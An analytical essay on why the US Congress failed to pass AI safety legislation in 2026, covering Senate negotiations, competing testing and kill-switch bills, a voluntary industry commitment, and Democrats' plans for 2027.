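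Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development because he thought the country would lose its edge to China. On NBC on 13 September, he said he would recall the House and hold a vote "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it did not yet understand. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the coming six-week recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the recess.

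The case for caution is reasonable, because a badly written law could miss the real dangers or be hard to repeal. But Johnson could have asked a committee to start work on an existing House bill, which had three Republican sponsors, without promising a vote.

### The talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar

The bill most likely to pass that year was one that two Republicans, Cruz and majority leader John Thune, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It built on an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week.

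Thune and Klobuchar wanted to require AI companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them, according to Basu. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that negotiators were also discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

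That combination offered Republicans the preemption and Democrats the enforceable federal rules they had been asking for. But it went much further than the framework, in which the White House had warned Congress against "open-ended liability" and had not asked for any power to block a model. Even a deal between the three senators might not have survived Trump's veto.

One day after reporting that the bill had momentum, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far the legislation should go. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September there was almost no chance left to act before the midterms. Thune still thought the bill was the right approach but was unsure whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote, citing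 the short time left and the Senate's other priorities.

Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed at the end of the month that the talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. He was "frustrated by that", according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

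The senators had not released a text by mid-September, so it is hard to tell which provision caused the most trouble, though preemption is a likely candidate. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations, which would have made it harder for a deal to win support from others in her party. The prospect of a Democratic majority in January may also have made some Democrats less willing to settle.

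Anthropic seems to have played a part too. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), sources told Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with the company put it on hold. Anthropic might have wanted a stronger bill, a weaker one or just a different one, so the disagreements don't show that it was trying to avoid regulation.

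Anthropic had been confidentially circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft gives some idea of what the company was willing to accept. As The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required the organizations that evaluated models to have a license, and it would have overridden some state laws.

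Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. They were right on two points, since the FRONTIER Act would license outside evaluators and let the commerce secretary restrict a model without first going to a judge. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### The bills for mandatory testing and controls

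Several members of Congress wanted the government to test or control frontier models whether or not companies volunteered, but they disagreed about which agency should be in charge.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Agency | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (D) | National Security Agency would give guidance | Government testing before release |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | New board in the Commerce Department | Early access to models; safety plans; incident reports |
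| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department | Testing program covering risks such as loss of control |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Homeland Security Department | A "kill switch" in powerful models |

Warner announced the Secure AI Development Act in July. Developers would have to give the government access to their frontier models for testing, but they would not need its approval to release a model or have to fix problems the tests found. This is about the mildest form that mandatory testing can take, because the government could not use the act to stop the release of a model it found dangerous. The act would also set up voluntary reporting of safety incidents, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

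His September bill was stricter. It would create an AI Safety Board to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. Developers would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. These deadlines were looser than those in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which had Republican sponsors.

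On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, saying it had been "pared down as possible". Cruz objected on three grounds, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026):

- **Power.** The bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. Cruz preferred a role for "independent judges".
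- **State laws.** He said federal standards for advanced AI "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws".
- **Process.** He did not want Congress to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

His concern about power is fair, because a board that both sets and enforces standards could abuse that authority. A court could restrain it, but judges tend to work slowly and have little technical expertise, which could be a serious problem if a company planned to release a dangerous model within days. Cruz's complaint about process is less convincing. Passing an unnumbered bill without a hearing would be hasty, but he had been negotiating his own bill in private.

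The objection about state laws probably mattered most. Warner had kept his bill short and so had left out the provision Cruz most wanted. In an ordinary vote, the bill would have needed 13 Republicans even if every Democrat supported it, and very few Republicans had backed anything similar.

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Hawley argued in the Washington Post that models should undergo mandatory testing before release for national security reasons. Two weeks earlier, he had told reporters he was glad the administration was already doing some of this informally, but wanted "a little more process around it". He also planned to introduce a bill on AI companies' liability.

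Lieu and Moran's bill would go further than testing by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Voters can easily understand a kill switch, but it may be hard to build. Although a company can turn off a model running in its own data centers, it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

The number of bills was an obstacle. When bills put their programs in different departments, different committees tend to get involved, and their members may prefer their own version. Roll Call reported in mid-September that none of the bills seemed to have enough support to pass.

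### The voluntary commitment of 29 September

While the Senate was declining to consider Warner's bill, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with technology executives including Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Johnson had called for such a meeting two weeks earlier. Afterwards he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but did not commit to any legislation.

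Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and the executives. It made every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and listed steps to take. Johnson said the industry's principles included strong internal controls and internal and external reviews. Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people," when a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

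Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, made the opposite argument on the Senate floor. He asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves instead of maximizing profit. A voluntary commitment can still help, because companies that want to be careful can point to it when investors or staff press them to hurry. It does much less to restrain companies that would rather take the risk, and those are the companies the public most needs protection from.

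Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the administration's AI task force, thinks these promises have more force than critics allow. He and other officials argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. That law punishes companies for deceiving investors, so a company that misled them about safety could face lawsuits or penalties, but one that openly admitted to taking a dangerous risk might not have broken any promise to them.

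The signatories accepted that Congress or regulators might eventually have reason to make the steps binding, Roll Call reported. That was closer to Tillis's position than to Trump's earlier posts. But they set no date, and Republicans who wanted to delay legislation could now say the companies should have a chance to keep their word.

### The split inside the administration

Some of Trump's officials wanted more oversight than he publicly supported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles worked privately to encourage it, including through the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition, according to Curi.

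The Commerce Department and Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy were also competing for influence. Commerce had the advantage because it runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and controls many exports. An unnamed source told Curi that Kratsios's office was made up of "thinkers" without comparable powers. The White House called reports of the rivalry "fake news", and Kratsios said, "We're one team."

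One of their unsettled questions was whether to create an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private, industry-funded organization that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body for AI would fit the framework's preference for industry-led standards, and supporters could argue that it would not be a new federal rulemaking body. Sacks opposed the idea anyway, saying there was already "a thicket of laws" that applied to AI.

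In the autumn Trump set up a "super intelligence" task force to bring this work together. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became Trump's new AI czar and was expected to bring some order to the group. Kupor, who directs the federal government's personnel office and previously worked in Silicon Valley, told Curi that static legislation could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. He thought the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, much as the framework had proposed.

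The group had 120 days. If that period began in early October, it would end around the beginning of February 2027, a month after the new Congress convened. Republicans who wanted the administration's considered view would then get it too late to pass a bill while they still controlled both chambers.

Kupor's worry about obsolete laws is a better reason to let an agency update technical standards than to have no law at all, because Congress could require testing and leave the tests to experts. The split also made it harder for lawmakers to know what Trump would sign, since Sacks's allies might persuade him to veto a bill that a senator had negotiated with Bessent's allies.

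### The Democrats' own divisions

Democrats were more united than Republicans in seeing AI as urgent, but they disagreed about what to do. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced AI development. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan Senate committee with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, while Warner wanted testing.

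Others besides Republicans doubted that a pause would work. Amodei said he would be open to one if it was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thought that unlikely. Nuala O'Connor, an AI governance expert, questioned whether the government had a legal mechanism for an industry-wide pause, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Congress could try to create one, but it would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for developers to know when they were committing a crime.

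The Democrats also disagreed about preemption. Klobuchar was helping to negotiate a draft that included it, while Cantwell wanted a strong federal standard first. House leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, even though some House Democrats disliked her bill's preemption provision.

These divisions made it harder for Republicans to find seven Democratic votes. Trump would not have signed a bill strict enough for Sanders, so Cruz had to look for support among more moderate Democrats. These moderates had reason to worry that voters and activists would accuse them of giving the industry what it wanted. But Republicans chaired every committee in 2026 and could have put a bill to a vote to find out where Democrats stood.

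### The lame-duck session

Cruz's remark about a possible markup sustained hopes for the lame-duck session. Schatz had also wanted Congress to use that session, and said the Senate should return even before the election if AI caused a catastrophe.

The last post-election session gave little reason for optimism. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of 2024, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the elections. Republicans had just won control of the Senate and could expect a better deal by waiting.

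In late 2026, Republicans had more reason than Democrats to compromise, because in January they would lose the power to choose which bills to consider. But any bill still needed the votes of seven Democrats, and few were likely to give up state laws in December when their own party could write the next draft. The best argument for Democrats to settle early was that Trump would still be president in January and could veto a bill they wrote.

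Congress does not seem to have used the opportunity. In December, Newsweek still described AI bills as waiting for action, and members were already discussing what the next Congress would do. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing" (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Her criticism is too harsh on Hawley and Obernolte, who had both written serious bills, but it fairly describes what their leaders had brought to the floor on AI safety.

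### What Democrats plan for 2027

Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats in January, according to a letter of 19 November from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). With 56 seats, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's members in the Senate, and two thirds of the House.

John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote the letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a "day-one plan". He wanted outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also proposed a select committee on AI. The next day, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

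Van Hollen had made AI central to his campaign. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safeguards and liability for companies whose products cause harm, and proposed changing congressional procedures so that powerful corporations could not hold up bills indefinitely. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that, in his reply to Hickenlooper, he proposed moving existing bipartisan bills through the Senate, setting up a joint committee with the House, and having existing committees oversee the industry more closely.

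Schumer's spokesperson said he had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on "comprehensive legislation" and would be ready in January. Giella cites a late-November tally that had 16 senators supporting Schumer, six supporting Van Hollen and about 31 who were undecided or had not made their position clear. Three more opposed Schumer without naming an alternative. The contest was still open, but both candidates were promising to make AI a priority.

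Some Democrats were also converging on a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human control. This was narrower than the ban Sanders and Casar had proposed. Van Hollen wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement where it could let AI agents escape human control, and Hickenlooper wanted the Senate to consider a ban. Reason reported in November that Casar, too, was calling such a ban a priority. Such a ban would be easier to defend than a pause on all advanced AI, but AI companies already use their models to help with research, so Congress would have to decide how much of that help to allow.

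Slotkin went further on 6 December, calling for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to China. She represents a swing state and had not called for a pause before. Her position suggests that support for a pause was spreading beyond the party's left, though one senator is weak evidence of a trend.

She also wanted a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Unlike most joint committees, it could write legislation for both chambers. A similar committee for AI could avoid the jurisdictional disputes that made the framework hard to enact. But existing chairs would have to give up some of their power, and they may prefer a select committee that investigates and leaves the bills to them. House Democrats had been preparing for a select committee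 with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran were launching a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Whitesides called doing nothing or banning AI "a false choice". A caucus cannot pass bills out of committee, but it could help Democrats find the Republican votes they would need to override a veto.

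Commentators disagree about how much the new majorities can achieve. Basu wrote in September that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably until early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Smith, writing after the election, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Tougher oversight is more likely than a federal standard, because committees can question executives and demand documents without Trump's signature.

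To make testing requirements law, Democrats could add them to the annual defense bill, a tactic Republicans had used. Trump would then have to accept the requirements or veto the whole bill. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him on New Year's Day. Many Republicans voted for the override, but they had helped write the bill, and Trump had less than three weeks left in office.
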